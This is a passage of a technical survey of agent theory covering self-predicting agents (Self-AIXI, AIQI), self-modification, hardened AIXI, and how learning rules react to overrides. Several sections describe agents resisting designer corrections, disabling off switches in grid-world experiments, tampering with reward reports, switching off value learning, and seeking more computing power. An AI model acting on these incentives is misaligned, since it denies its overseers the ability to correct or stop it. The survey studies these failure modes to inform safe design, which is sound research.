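In another respect, the condition is stricter than the conclusion requires. After ten correct presses, the agent with two buttons has a shortfall below 0.005. A single wrong press would rule out the greedy policy and leave a shortfall of 0.5, more than a hundred times as large. The agent therefore fails the condition, even though it presses the right button every time.

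Catt and colleagues define the condition for Self-AIXI's own policy, which would make the shortfall V* − V^π_S, but their proof needs it for the predicted behaviour ζ. The agent on the shore would swim once in the water, so its own policy has no shortfall there. It therefore meets the condition as they define it but still never crosses. The convergence theorem, read literally, is therefore false, and it needs the stronger assumption about ζ.

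Catt and colleagues only conjecture that Self-AIXI is sensible off-policy, except in some exotic classes of environments. The island is not an exotic environment, and the problem there comes from the self-model's prior. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* calls the sensible off-policy condition slightly unnatural and notes that nobody has shown it to hold for any combination of policy and environment classes.

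### Leaving out the update

An agent that does not treat its present action as evidence escapes the original example. With one chance to jump, it keeps the weights it had on the shore and values jumping at

(1 − δ) · 1 + δ · 0 = 1 − δ

If δ is below 0.5, the agent jumps and then swims. The self-model wrongly predicted that the agent would stay, but its prediction about the water was good enough.

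The escape fails when the crossing requires more than one good decision. Suppose that after jumping, the agent can either turn back, which is worth 0.3, or take a first stroke. After the first stroke, it can either finish the crossing, which is worth 1, or sink, which is worth 0. The self-model gives weight 1 − δ to a policy that stays, but would turn back if it were in the water and would finish if it had taken the first stroke. It gives weight δ to a policy that jumps, takes the first stroke and then sinks.

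On the shore, this agent values jumping at (1 − δ) · 0.3, so it stays. If it were in the water, the jump would be part of its history, and past actions count as evidence even for a causal reasoner. Only the second policy jumps, so the agent would expect to sink after the first stroke and would turn back. Halfway across, it would finish, because finishing is worth 1 and sinking 0. For any δ above 0, its real policy is again the one to which it gave probability 1 − δ, and it again receives 0.5 when it could have had 1. Leaving out the update prevents a mistaken belief about the agent's next decision, but not one the agent would form after taking an unexpected action.

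### Wyeth's theorem on self-trust

Wyeth tried to replace the disputed condition with a more transparent one. His agent is a one-step planner with a joint mixture ρ over actions and percepts, and its environment ψ is deterministic. The agent trusts itself to degree 1 − δ if, for every history,

ρ ≥ (1 − δ) · ψπ_S

where ψπ_S is the combination of the real environment and the agent's real policy. The theorem was that for every ε > 0 there is some δ > 0 such that an agent with this much self-trust comes within ε of the optimal value. Wyeth summarised the idea as "If you are locally optimizing and expect to continue, you are nearly globally optimal."

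This would have been an attractive result because the agent only has to believe, with enough confidence, that it is a one-step planner, which is true, rather than assume that it will act well. Wyeth also argued that this self-trust would last. In a deterministic environment, no percept can count against the true hypothesis, and neither can the agent's own actions unless it chooses at random between equally good ones. If there is always a single best action and discounting is geometric, the agent would therefore remain near-optimal forever.

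The idea behind the proof was continuity. A one-step planner that knows its policy exactly is optimal, so Wyeth expected one that was almost certain of its policy to be almost optimal.

Wyeth later added a note that the proof is broken. The proof expands the agent's value as a series of maxima over later actions, but this is wrong because the agent may underestimate the values of off-policy actions. He wrote that he did not think the theorem was true as stated, though a specially chosen "cooperative" reflective oracle might allow a repair. He had suggested such oracles for games between copies of the same agent, but had not studied them. He did not announce a repair in the title of any post he published up to August 2026.

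The island example confirms his doubt. Its environment is deterministic, and the self-model gives the real policy a weight of 1 − δ. The theorem would therefore require the agent's value to approach 1 as δ goes to zero, but it stays at 0.5. Continuity fails because confidence of 1 − δ in what the agent will do overall doesn't limit errors about what follows an action that has a probability of only δ.

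Wyeth's argument about lasting self-trust still applies in the example, but to the agent's disadvantage, because each day on the shore makes the agent more certain of its real policy, which is a bad one. He notes that a designer could avoid the problem by building the agent to plan its later actions instead of predicting them, but that agent could not consider that something might interfere with its later choices.

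### Random exploration

The random actions that Kim and Lee add to Self-AIXI, at a rate τ, also let them remove the disputed condition. Their result needs the following assumptions:

- The environment mixture ξ covers the true environment ν.
- The self-model ζ covers the policy that the agent really follows, including its random actions.
- There are finitely many actions and percepts, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and discounting is geometric.
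- The rate τ is above 0 and never falls, so that after every history the agent takes each of its |A| actions with probability at least τ/|A|.

A reflective oracle can supply a suitable self-model, and for that purpose Kim and Lee let the agent break ties at random. Under these assumptions, the agent is asymptotically ε-optimal, meaning that with probability 1, the difference between V* and its own value in the true environment eventually stays below any level above ε. This is a stronger kind of result than matching AIXI because it concerns the true environment and actual rewards. AIXI itself cannot achieve it. Kim and Lee cite a 2011 theorem by Lattimore and Hutter that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically ε-optimal for any ε below 1/4.

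The proof begins with the distance β between the agent's prediction of its whole future and the true probabilities. Learning drives β to zero along the agent's history. Now consider any plan of m actions, however unattractive it looks. The real policy carries it out by chance with probability at least (τ/|A|)^m. If the agent were badly wrong about what follows the plan, it would also be noticeably wrong about its future as a whole. The expected error in the value of the plan's last action is therefore at most

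2β · (|A|/τ)^m

For a plan of any fixed length, this goes to zero with β.

It remains to get from single actions to the whole future. Let the gap and the shortfall now refer to the agent's real policy in the true environment, and let a′ be the action for which Q* exceeds the real policy's Q by the most. Kim and Lee show that

shortfall(h) ≤ gap(h) + γ · (expected shortfall after a′)

They apply this inequality again to the shortfall after a′, and so on for L steps. The remainder is at most γ^L, because no shortfall exceeds 1. The gap at each step is at most 2τ plus errors that learning removes. Catt and colleagues had to assume that the shortfall after an avoided action resembles the shortfall on the agent's normal path. Kim and Lee instead trace what happens after the avoided actions, which they can do because random exploration keeps the agent's predictions about those actions accurate.

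They write out the lemmas that are particular to Self-AIXI and leave the remaining steps as a near-verbatim repetition of their proof for another agent. They say only that ε depends on τ. Adding up the terms gives a long-run shortfall of at most

2τ/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, this is 0.04 when τ = 0.0002, but 4 when τ = 0.02, which is too large for a useful guarantee. An agent that looks far ahead must therefore explore very rarely for the guarantee to be useful.

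### What exploration does to the island

Take τ = 0.0002. With two actions, an agent that intends to stay now jumps by accident with probability 0.0001. When there is a single chance to jump, the real policy and "jump, then sink" both have some probability of jumping, so a jump no longer proves that the agent will sink:

P(real policy | jump) = 0.0001(1 − δ) / [0.0001(1 − δ) + δ]

The value of jumping is above one half only if δ is below about 0.0001. The agent still stays ashore with a doubt of δ = 0.01, but at δ = 0.00001 jumping has a value of about 0.91. The example therefore no longer works for every δ above 0.

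In the daily version, the agent's doubts halve each day while the chance of an accidental jump stays the same. Suppose it gives 0.99 to a policy that always intends to stay but would swim if it jumped, and divides 0.01 among the sinkers as before. The predicted probability of swimming after a jump is about 0.02 on the first day and 0.39 on the sixth. On the seventh day it reaches 0.56 and the agent would rather jump, so its real policy can no longer be to stay for ever. An accidental jump would take 10,000 days on average, so the agent will probably change its mind before one happens. The possibility of an accident is enough, because it makes a jump compatible with being a swimmer.

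By the same reasoning, a version of Wyeth's theorem still holds. If the agent knows its environment, explores at the rate τ and gives its real policy a weight of at least 1 − δ, then β is at most δ from the start. For any fixed τ, a small enough δ brings the shortfall below 2τ/(1 − γ) or as close to it as one likes. But the bound requires unrealistically high self-trust. With γ = 0.99, the agent has to follow plans of 459 steps before the leftover term falls to 0.01. With two actions and τ = 0.0002, each step multiplies the possible error by 10,000, so δ would have to be about 10^−1836. The island example requires much less self-trust because its plan has only two steps.

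The long-run guarantee is similarly weak because it sets no date by which the agent will be near-optimal. It also relies on actions that the agent would not choose itself. While the agent still expects to drown, it sees each accidental jump as a pure loss, so the exploration has to come from a designer or from noise. Wyeth had already used noise this way, in a setting where something outside the agent sometimes replaces its chosen action with another. If a random action does drown the agent, the agent still counts as optimal from then on, because no policy can do better.

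### Predicting rewards without predicting actions

Kim and Lee developed this proof for an agent they designed, Universal AI with Q-Induction (AIQI). AIQI has no model of its environment or of itself. It uses a Bayesian mixture to predict the total discounted reward that will follow each action, and it takes the action with the highest prediction, except when it explores at random. Its later actions affect those totals, so AIQI predicts their results, but it never represents the actions separately.

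The total reward for an action becomes known only after many more steps. AIQI therefore adds up rewards over a fixed number of steps H, rounds the total to one of M levels, and keeps N separate predictors, each of which records only every Nth total. Because N is larger than H, the proof can follow a hypothetical plan for a stretch of future steps without needing the missing totals. For a shortfall of at most 0.1 with γ = 0.99, the theorem requires τ of at most 0.0001, at least 10,000 levels, totals over 917 steps and at least 1,307 predictors.

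The only other substantial assumption is a grain of truth, meaning that each predictor's hypotheses include the true distribution of totals under AIQI's own policy. Under these conditions AIQI is asymptotically ε-optimal both in the true environment and under ξ, the mixture over which AIXI maximises expected reward. Kim and Lee extend the result to several interacting AIQI agents. Each eventually does nearly as well as it could against the others, so together they approach an ε-Nash equilibrium.

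The guarantee depends on the agent learning from its own conduct. Kim and Lee prove this with an environment that resembles the island. Each episode offers a safe first action that leads to a small reward at the end, say 0.3, and a bold one that earns 1 if the agent makes no mistake in the remaining steps and 0 otherwise. AIQI has to learn from the record of another policy, which tries both first actions but completes a bold start only 15 per cent of the time. Before discounting, AIQI learns to value the bold action at 0.15 and the safe one at 0.3, so it plays safe, even though it could have earned 1 by starting boldly and continuing correctly. The other policy explores every action, but its record reflects how well that policy follows a bold start rather than how well AIQI could.

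## Actions that change the agent's later goals or outputs

In the examples so far, the agent kept the same policy throughout, even when it did not know which policy it had. If an action can change the mechanism that determines later actions, an agent that predicts its original policy correctly may still be wrong about its later behaviour.

### Choosing the next policy or the next goal

In their 2016 paper on self-modification, Everitt and colleagues consider two kinds of change. In one version of their model, the agent chooses its next policy along with its action in the world. In the other, it chooses its next utility function, and its later self acts optimally according to that function. A utility function gives each history a score between 0 and 1. For a reward-based agent, which is a special case, the score is the latest reward.

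The two versions are closely related. For any ordinary policy, there is a utility function that equals 1 when the latest action agrees with the policy and 0 otherwise. An agent can therefore install any such policy by giving itself the goal of following it.

In their model, Everitt and colleagues deliberately exaggerate the agent's power by letting it make any change it can name at any step. If an agent with unlimited opportunities to damage itself would not use them, an agent with fewer opportunities should be safe too.

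### Three ways to value a change

To value a change, the agent needs to settle which utility function scores the future and which policy it expects to act. Suppose that the agent has utility function u and policy π, and that action a installs u′ and π′. Everitt and colleagues define three values:

- Hedonistic: Q_he(h,a) = E[ (1 − γ)u′(hae) + γV_he^π(hae) ]
- Ignorant: Q_ig(h,a) = E[ (1 − γ)u(hae) + γV_ig^π(hae) ]
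- Realistic: Q_re(h,a) = E[ (1 − γ)u(hae) + γV_re^π′(hae) ]

(They leave out the factor 1 − γ, which does not affect the ranking of actions.)

Hedonistic and ignorant agents both expect their present policy to keep choosing their actions. The hedonistic agent scores each step with the utility function it will have by then, while the ignorant agent scores every step with its present one. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it expects the policy it installs to take over. In this respect it resembles the sophisticated agent.

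Everitt and colleagues give the example of a program that plays chess through a text interface. Its designers want it to find good moves, but a bug in the interface lets the program send a command that sets its own utility function to 1 for every history.

Suppose that each time step is one game, that a win has utility 1 and anything else 0, and that the agent wins 60 per cent of its games when it plays as well as it can. Once every history has utility 1, it has no reason to prefer one move to another, and suppose it then wins only 10 per cent. Suppose also that it can install a policy that resigns every game. In each case it plays the current game properly and makes no further changes. With γ = 0.99, the values are:

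| Change made during the first game | Hedonistic | Ignorant | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Install the goal that scores everything 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.105 |
| Install the policy that always resigns | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.006 |

The realistic value of the easy goal is 0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.105, because the agent plays one good game and then many bad ones. This column also shows how well the agent would really do by its original goal.

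### What each agent does

The hedonistic agent installs the easy goal. Everitt and colleagues prove that this is always optimal for it, because every later score is then 1, the maximum. Predicting its later moves would not stop it, because it would foresee losing most of its games but expect to score each loss as 1. Everitt and colleagues suggest that, in the worst case, the agent would then care only about surviving to keep getting its new scores, and people might find it hard to stop. It might instead not care whether anyone switched it off.

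The ignorant agent gives all three options the same value. It expects to keep playing well whatever it installs, so it has no reason to damage itself or to avoid doing so. If it tossed a coin before each game to decide whether to install the resigning policy, it would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of still playing properly after ten games.

If the realistic agent's first policy is optimal by the realistic value, every policy it later installs also acts optimally by the original utility function, along the history that the agent actually produces. The proof takes each step in turn. Suppose an optimal agent installed a policy that would act badly after some percept. It could have had the same effect on the world while installing its first policy again, which would act well after that percept. Since the agent gives every percept a positive probability, this alternative has a strictly higher value,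 which contradicts the assumption that the agent was optimal.

The agent may still make harmless changes, such as installing a faster program that behaves the same way. Everitt and colleagues see this as an advantage over a utility function that penalises all self-modification, because a function that allows only the useful changes would be hard to write.

The theorem covers changes to the utility function but not changes to the evidence that function receives. A realistic chess player would not rewrite its goal. But if that goal is to receive reward, the player might tamper with the chess program so that the program reports wins that never happened.

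### Is self-modification harmless only for realistic agents?

Everitt and colleagues conclude that the option to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of a change and judges them by its current utility function.

They acknowledge that a realistic agent performs well almost by definition, because they measure performance by the expected utility of what really happens, scored by the original utility function, and the realistic agent maximises this quantity. But their theorem goes further than Bill Hibbard's 2012 result that there is an optimal policy that never modifies itself. An ignorant agent also has such a policy, but it may choose another that it rates equally highly and damage itself. The newer theorem shows that a realistic agent is safe whichever optimal policy it follows.

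The claim that other agents are unsafe should also be read as meaning only that they are not guaranteed to be safe. An ignorant agent that always broke ties in favour of leaving itself unchanged would do just as well in the chess example. Designers could try to build in this rule, but the agent would have to identify which actions change the agent itself. A rover cannot use the rule to avoid a rock if it cannot predict that hitting the rock could damage its computer.

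The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The agent finds the best action exactly, however much calculation this takes.
- It knows how each change will affect its later behaviour, because the action names the new policy or goal. Everitt and colleagues want future work to replace this with an ability to learn such effects.
- Its model of the world is correct. Otherwise the theorem guarantees only that its changes look harmless by its own beliefs.
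- The world responds to what the agent does and not to its internal workings. This excludes a Newcomb predictor that reads the agent's program before filling the box, where an agent could gain by rewriting itself.
- Only the agent itself makes changes.

Even when all of these conditions hold, "harmless" means harmless by the original goal. Suppose the designers want the chess player to go easier on beginners, which would lower its win rate to 50 per cent. By its current goal, accepting the change from the next game onwards is worth 0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.501, while keeping its goal is worth 0.6. The agent therefore has a reason to resist the correction. If its designers built it to revise its goal as it learns what people value, it may have a reason to turn this learning off. It may also remove the random exploration that Kim and Lee's guarantee depends on, because exploring usually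 lowers its expected utility.

### Small errors of choice can grow

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, dropped the assumption of perfect optimisation. They considered an agent whose choice at the start is worth at most ε less than the best one. If the agent can rewrite itself, its expected loss at step t, compared with going back to its first policy, can be as large as

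min( ε / γ^(t−1), 1 )

on a scale where the highest value is 1. The reason is that a loss of δ at step t counts for only γ^(t−1) · δ at the start, so a small allowance for error now can permit a very large loss later.

For example, suppose the chess player accepts errors of up to 0.01. It could install a policy that plays well for 459 games and resigns every game after that. Measured from the first game, the loss is only 0.6 × 0.99^459, or about 0.006, so the agent might do it. By game 460, it has lost all the reward that was still available. If the same kind of agent could not modify itself, it would have to choose within 0.01 of the best at every game, so it would never fall more than 0.01 behind.

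The change does almost no harm by the agent's own discounted standard. But it matters if the designers care about the distant future and added the discount factor for convenience. Tětek and colleagues think this would often be true, because optimising the long-term future directly may take too much computation.

Errors in an agent's knowledge do not build up in this way. An agent that optimises perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function, world model or discount factor never adopts a policy that it judges to be worse. Its errors can still cause substantial losses. If each of its predictions of the next percept is off by at most 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the bound on its loss is about 0.18. But this bound is the same with or without self-modification and does not grow with time.

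These are worst cases, and many agents would do better. Tětek and colleagues also leave open whether an agent that could reason about its own errors would be more reluctant to modify itself. In their model, such reasoning might not help, because it would be subject to the same errors.

An agent may also rewrite how it learns. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) examines when such an agent keeps the guarantee that, given enough data, it will do nearly as well as its best available hypothesis, whatever process produces the data. The guarantee survives self-modification exactly when there is a fixed limit on the capacity of all the hypotheses the agent could reach by modifying itself. Capacity is roughly how many different patterns a set of hypotheses can fit. Without such a limit, an agent could keep giving itself more flexible hypotheses until its success on past data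 was a poor predictor of its success on new data.

### Learning to predict one's own values

A realistic agent has to predict what its modified self would do. This is hard if the modification is an improvement, because an agent with little computing power cannot calculate in time what it would choose if it had more. Hibbard's *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (2015) avoids this calculation by having the agent learn from its own record.

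At step t, the agent looks back and gives each earlier step i a value based on the utilities it has received since:

v(i) = (1 − γ) · (u_i + γu_(i+1) + … + γ^(t−i)u_t) / (1 − γ^(t−i+1))

(Hibbard's version again lacks the factor 1 − γ.) Each step's value is a weighted average of utilities. If γ = 0.9 and the agent has received utilities of 0, 1 and 1, the first step has the value 1.71/2.71, or about 0.63. The agent adds these values to its record of actions and observations, then looks for the program that best explains the whole record, preferring short programs. It uses this program to predict the value that will follow each possible next action, and takes the action with the highest predicted value.

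The agent looks only one action ahead and assumes nothing about the form it will take later. If more computing power has led to better results in the past, the program can include this pattern and predict the benefit of a further upgrade. Hibbard compares this to chess programs, whose playing strength rises with search depth regularly enough that people can predict how strong an improved program will be before they build it. Because he limits the agent to programs with fixed memory and a fixed number of repetitions, a computer could in principle carry out the whole procedure, though it would take a great deal of computation.

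Hibbard's agent is closest to the realistic agent among the three that Everitt and colleagues describe. It scores its record with a single utility function, and the scores reflect what the agent did after it was modified. But it has to learn the effects of a modification from experience, so its response to a new kind of damage depends on how well its program generalises.

Hibbard was mainly concerned with an agent whose utility comes from human judgements. It could raise its utility by making people easier to please. If it always uses people's current values, it has an incentive to change those values. If the designers instead fix the values it uses for each decision but update them from time to time, it may have an incentive to rewrite itself to prevent the updates.

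His solution is to use people's current values but check whether an action has changed them. The agent estimates how people would have valued the events that followed the action before it acted, and how they value the same events afterwards. If the estimates are 0.5 and 0.8, the increase of 0.3 comes from a change in the people, so the agent gives the action a value of 0. The strictest version disqualifies the action if there is an increase at any later date, while a looser version disqualifies it only if the average change is positive.

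The check applies to past actions, so it protects people only if the agent's program learns to predict a value of 0 for similar actions in future. Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof of this, and suggests instead estimating how likely it is. The strict version may also rule out too much, because people can come to value something more after learning about it.

### A robot that radiation disrupts

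The environment can also change an agent that does not want to change itself. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed the most extreme model of this in 2012. Their agent is just a collection of bits in the memory of the machine that computes its world, so the world can overwrite any part of the agent. Wyeth and Hutter accept that the model seems to capture every problem of being part of the world, but they doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

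Wyeth uses a simpler case, which Samuel Alexander suggested to him. A robot cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where the radiation in some rooms is strong enough to flip bits in its computer and make it misbehave. Suppose the robot malfunctions on eight out of ten visits to these rooms, and that cleaning one properly is worth 1, malfunctioning there is worth 0, and working elsewhere is worth 0.5.

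AIXI assumes that it will choose its later actions, so it values entering the room at 1, but its average reward after entering is only 0.2. Experience does not correct the mistake. After AIXI enters the room, drives into a wall and receives no reward, it learns that driving into walls is a bad idea. It does not learn that it is likely to do so again, because it assigns no probabilities to its own actions and treats the bad ones as if someone else had chosen them. It therefore keeps going back, each time planning to avoid the wall.

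A robot that predicts its own actions can learn from the same record. Suppose that it estimates its chance of behaving properly in the room as

(proper visits + 1) / (all visits + 2)

After ten visits to the room, two of which went properly, the robot estimates its chance of working properly there as 3/12 = 0.25. Entering is then worth less than working elsewhere, so the robot stays out. Predicting its own behaviour this way can also keep the robot from correcting a mistake, because if it wrongly expects to malfunction in a safe room, it may never go in and find out.

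AIXI can detect some effects of its own hardware. Nate Soares described a game in which a box destroys the prizes inside it if the agent's computer gives off too much heat. Wyeth replies that an approximation of AIXI that controls its own calculations could learn to avoid this, because the loss of the prizes appears in its percepts. But AIXI would fail to learn if the heat made its computer take actions that AIXI had not chosen.

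### Hardened AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter devised a version of AIXI that can learn about such failures. Wyeth calls it hardened AIXI, after the practice of hardening electronics against radiation. To describe the failures, let f(a′ | h,a) be the probability that the agent performs action a′ after history h when its program has chosen a. (In general, f may also depend on the agent's earlier choices.) If the program follows policy π, the agent's actual behaviour is the corrupted policy

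(f∘π)(a′ | h) = Σ_a f(a′ | h,a) · π(a | h)

Hardened AIXI ignores its record of the actions it performed. At every step it uses its past percepts to recalculate what it would have chosen at each earlier step, and it plans from a history that contains these choices instead. The robot's history now shows that it chose to pick up the waste and then found itself against a wall. This looks like a fact about the room, so the robot can learn it as AIXI learns anything else about its environment.

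This reinterpretation is exact. Let μ be the real environment, and let μ_f be an environment that first applies the corruption f to the agent's choice and then responds as μ would. Hardened AIXI, with its actions corrupted, has the same expected reward in μ as ordinary AIXI in μ_f with its actions intact. If μ and f are both computable, μ_f is one of the environments that AIXI already considers.

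The agent can notice that its choices sometimes fail to take effect even if it doesn't believe that they come from a computer. After engineers have interfered with its hardware in small, reversible ways, it could infer that crushing the hardware would make its choices fail permanently.

A practical approximation of AIXI improves as it gets more computing power, so when it recalculates its past choices, it may find better ones than it made at the time. It could mistake its earlier errors for corruption and conclude that it should acquire more computing power to prevent such errors.

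### What self-prediction handles without hardening

Wyeth argues that a one-step planner can deal with most corruption without this addition. If the planner uses a reflective oracle and its joint mixture ξ covers the environment ν and the corruption f, it learns to predict what it will really do, malfunctions included. As a substitute for random exploration, Wyeth also assumes that f gives every action at least some fixed chance of occurring. The agent's values then converge to the correct ones for its corrupted policy:

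Q_ξ(h,a) → Q_ν^(f∘π)(h,a)

Wyeth distinguishes two kinds of corruption. In a noisy situation, the agent usually performs the action it chose but sometimes performs another at random. Choosing the action it wants is still the best it can do, and it accounts for the noise when valuing earlier actions. In an out-of-control situation, its choice has no effect on what it does, so no choice is wrong. But it can foresee the situation and avoid it, as the robot does when it stays out of the room.

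The self-predictor does less well when the corruption systematically changes its current action. Suppose a robot earns 1 for turning left and 0 for turning right, but someone has crossed its wires so that it always turns the opposite way to the one it chooses. The self-predictor estimates the value of the actions it performs, not the ones it chooses, so it chooses left, turns right and earns 0 every time. Hardened AIXI learns that choosing left earns 0 and choosing right earns 1, so it chooses right.

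Wyeth considers the self-predictor's answer fairly reasonable, because a decision theory should identify the action we want to take if we have control. This is a fair defence of the self-predictor's preferences, but a robot with crossed wires also needs to know which command will produce the action it wants.

### How learning rules respond to overrides

Practical learning algorithms differ in similar ways. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies a standard decision process with an added rule, P_A(a | π,s), which gives the probability that the agent performs action a in state s when its policy is π. The rule can represent a supervisor who overrides the agent, a damaged motor or a limit on what the agent may do. It can depend on the whole policy, so it also covers a supervisor who inspects the agent before letting it act.

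Q-learning estimates the value of an action from the reward that follows it and the value of the best action in the next state. Because it assumes that the agent will take this best action, it learns the values that would be correct if the agent's actions were never overridden. Sarsa, another standard algorithm, uses the value of the agent's next action instead. When actions can be overridden, the next action could be the one the policy selects or the one the agent performs, so Langlois and Everitt define a version for each. Virtual Sarsa uses the selected action and learns the same values as Q-learning. Empirical Sarsa uses the performed action. Like Wyeth's self-predictor, it therefore accounts for later overrides but ignores any override of the current action. Evolution strategies compare whole policies by the total reward they earn, which includes the effects of every override.

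They tested these algorithms in two small grid worlds from 2017. In one, a bottle of whisky gives the agent a small reward but makes many of its later moves random. In the other, a supervisor may stop the agent before it reaches its goal unless it first disables its off switch. The trained agents behaved as follows:

| Algorithm | Drinks the whisky | Disables the off switch |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Yes | No |
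| Virtual Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Evolution strategies | No | Yes |

No algorithm did what a designer would want in both worlds. An agent that foresees losing control avoids the whisky, but it also disables the switch for the same reason. In another experiment, where a supervisor checked the agent's policy before allowing it to act, the algorithms again differed in how far they adapted to the oversight.

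The results also show that learning about the policy it is following isn't enough to make an agent respond to overrides, since Virtual Sarsa learns this way and ignores them. The designers of the grid worlds had suggested that this kind of learning explains why Sarsa responds to overrides, in contrast to Q-learning, which learns about the best policy.

Designers can get the behaviour they want in both the whisky and off-switch worlds if they decide separately how to record each kind of interference. If Q-learning records the move that the drunken agent selected instead of the one it made, the whisky's effects become part of the environment, and the agent learns to avoid the bottle. Hardened AIXI relies on the same change. For the off switch, designers can keep recording the actions performed, so the agent continues to ignore the switch. This approach works only when the interference depends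 on what the policy would do in the current state, and not on the rest of the policy.

Langlois and Everitt's convergence proofs cover algorithms that store a separate value for each state-action pair and try every pair infinitely often, but not the large neural networks that many later systems use.

A later proposal makes accepting interruptions part of the goal, so that it does not depend on the learning rule. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) defines a corrigible goal as interruptible if the possibility of an interruption through a designated channel never changes which actions are best. An agent with such a goal would have no reason to disable its off switch, even if it fully expected someone to use it. The goal should also not reward the agent for causing its own correction. One can test for this by capping the value of every outcome in which the goal has changed at the value it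 would have had with the goal intact. If the cap changes which action is best, the agent had something to gain from the goal change itself. An agent could also escape correction by building another agent that resists it, so under the strongest definition, any agent it has an incentive to create must meet the same standard.

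## What computable agents achieve

Nobody can run the ideal agents Self-AIXI and AIQI, but researchers have built small programs that work in roughly the same way, using a fast statistical predictor in place of the incomputable mixtures. Other researchers have studied what an agent with limited computing time can believe about its own choices, and how it could learn to choose well.

### Self-prediction inside a search

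Catt and colleagues started from MC-AIXI-CTW, an approximation of AIXI that Joel Veness and others had published about a decade earlier. It learns about its environment by context-tree weighting, which predicts the next bit of a sequence from the bits just before it. The method averages over many models that use different amounts of the recent past, and the computation per prediction grows only in proportion to the longest stretch of past bits considered.

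The program chooses actions using Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures and concentrates on the actions that have looked best so far. Once a simulation leaves the part of the tree that the search has explored, the original program picks the remaining actions at random. The self-predicting version instead predicts them with a second context tree, trained on the agent's own past actions.

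Both versions therefore search, so the self-predicting one is closer to AlphaZero than to Self-AIXI as defined.

Catt and colleagues compared the two in five small environments, running each agent once in each environment for 10,000 steps, with 500 simulations per step. These are the average rewards per step over the last 2,000 steps:

| Environment | Random continuation | Self-prediction |
|---|---|---|
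| Cheese Maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| 4×4 Grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Kuhn poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |

Each environment has its own reward scale, so only scores in the same row are comparable. Self-prediction did clearly better in the first three environments, but Catt and colleagues saw no significant difference in the other two. They add that the original program can also reach optimal performance given more data and computing time.

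Rock-paper-scissors shows why self-prediction might help. Suppose the opponent plays rock again whenever it has just won with rock, and otherwise plays at random. When it plays at random, every move has an expected immediate reward of 0, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1. Scissors is still the best move in those rounds, because it loses only to rock, and after such a loss the agent can win the next round with paper. On average, this strategy guarantees a win in one round out of four, for an average reward of 0.25 per round.

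Scissors is better than the other moves only if the agent follows a loss with paper. If a simulation picks the next move at random, the average reward after the loss is 0, and the advantage disappears. A self-model that has learned to expect paper gives the right value. But the agent looks only four steps ahead in this game, so the search can probably find the follow-up without a self-model. The agent looks two steps ahead in poker and twelve in the grid, which may explain why self-prediction made a difference in the grid but not in the two games.

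The experiment had only one run per environment, so it can't show how much the results vary between runs. In rock-paper-scissors, luck alone could change an average over 2,000 rounds by about 0.02, so the gap of 0.05 is weak evidence of a difference. The gaps in the first three environments are much larger, but one unlucky run could still account for part of them.

### Predicting totals directly

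AIQI, the agent that Kim and Lee designed, predicts the total reward over the next H steps without simulating anything. It values an action a by the average of the possible totals z, weighted by their predicted probabilities ψ(z | h,a):

Q̂(h,a) = Σ_z z · ψ(z | h,a)

An example shows why AIQI needs several predictors. Suppose H is 4 and the agent is choosing its action at step 21. It knows the total for step 17, which is the sum of the rewards from steps 17 to 20, but the totals for steps 18, 19 and 20 are still incomplete. The agent uses four predictors in turn, and the one it consults at step 21 has a complete record of the totals for steps 1, 5, 9, 13 and 17, along with every action and percept in between.

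Kim and Lee's program, AIQI-CTW, used a context tree for each predictor. They compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW in rock-paper-scissors, poker and the grid, running each experiment with eight random seeds. AIQI-CTW did better in all three environments when computing time was limited.

AIQI-CTW needs much less computation per decision than MC-AIXI-CTW. In the grid, it compares four actions with 13 possible totals each, so it needs 52 probabilities. MC-AIXI-CTW ran 40 simulations of 12 steps, or 480 simulated steps, for each decision. Kim and Lee had reduced the number of simulations to keep the running time manageable, and they note that MC-AIXI-CTW can reach optimal performance with orders of magnitude more computation. Their results therefore show that AIQI-CTW learns with little computation, but not that it would do better than MC-AIXI-CTW if both had ample time.

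Kim and Lee's optimality theorem does not cover the program they tested. The proof needs more predictors than steps in each total, and the program uses the same number of each. Catt and colleagues' program also falls short of the theory, because a context tree of limited depth is unlikely to contain the policy of an agent that runs 500 simulations before every action. Both programs learned anyway, so useful self-prediction does not seem to require a grain of truth in the strict sense.

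The experiments don't test whether an agent can become trapped by distrust of itself. A wrong turn in the grid or a lost hand of poker does little harm, and the agent can soon try again. Both groups also made their agents explore. Catt and colleagues' agents took a random action with probability 0.2 × 0.999^t at step t, which adds up to about 200 random actions per run, most of them early. An agent that explores this much sees what happens after actions it would otherwise avoid. Neither group ran a proper test, which would need something like the island and an agent that starts out distrusting itself and does not explore.

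### A market that prices statements

The programs above can be uncertain about their environment, but not about the results of their own calculations. An agent with limited time may also be uncertain about the result of a calculation it has not done. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, consider a choice between a certain reward of 0.6 and a reward equal to the 10^100th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. Standard Bayesian decision theory assumes that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows, so it offers no guidance beyond working out the digit. If that is impossible in practice, taking the 0.6 seems reasonable. An agent's own future choices raise the same problem, since they result from calculations it has not yet done.

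In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed the logical inductor as a way to handle such uncertainty. It works like a market in which every mathematical statement has a share that pays 1 if the statement is true. The share's price, between 0 and 1, serves as the statement's probability. The traders are computer programs that buy and sell shares each day, while a separate process gradually proves more statements. The main requirement is that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

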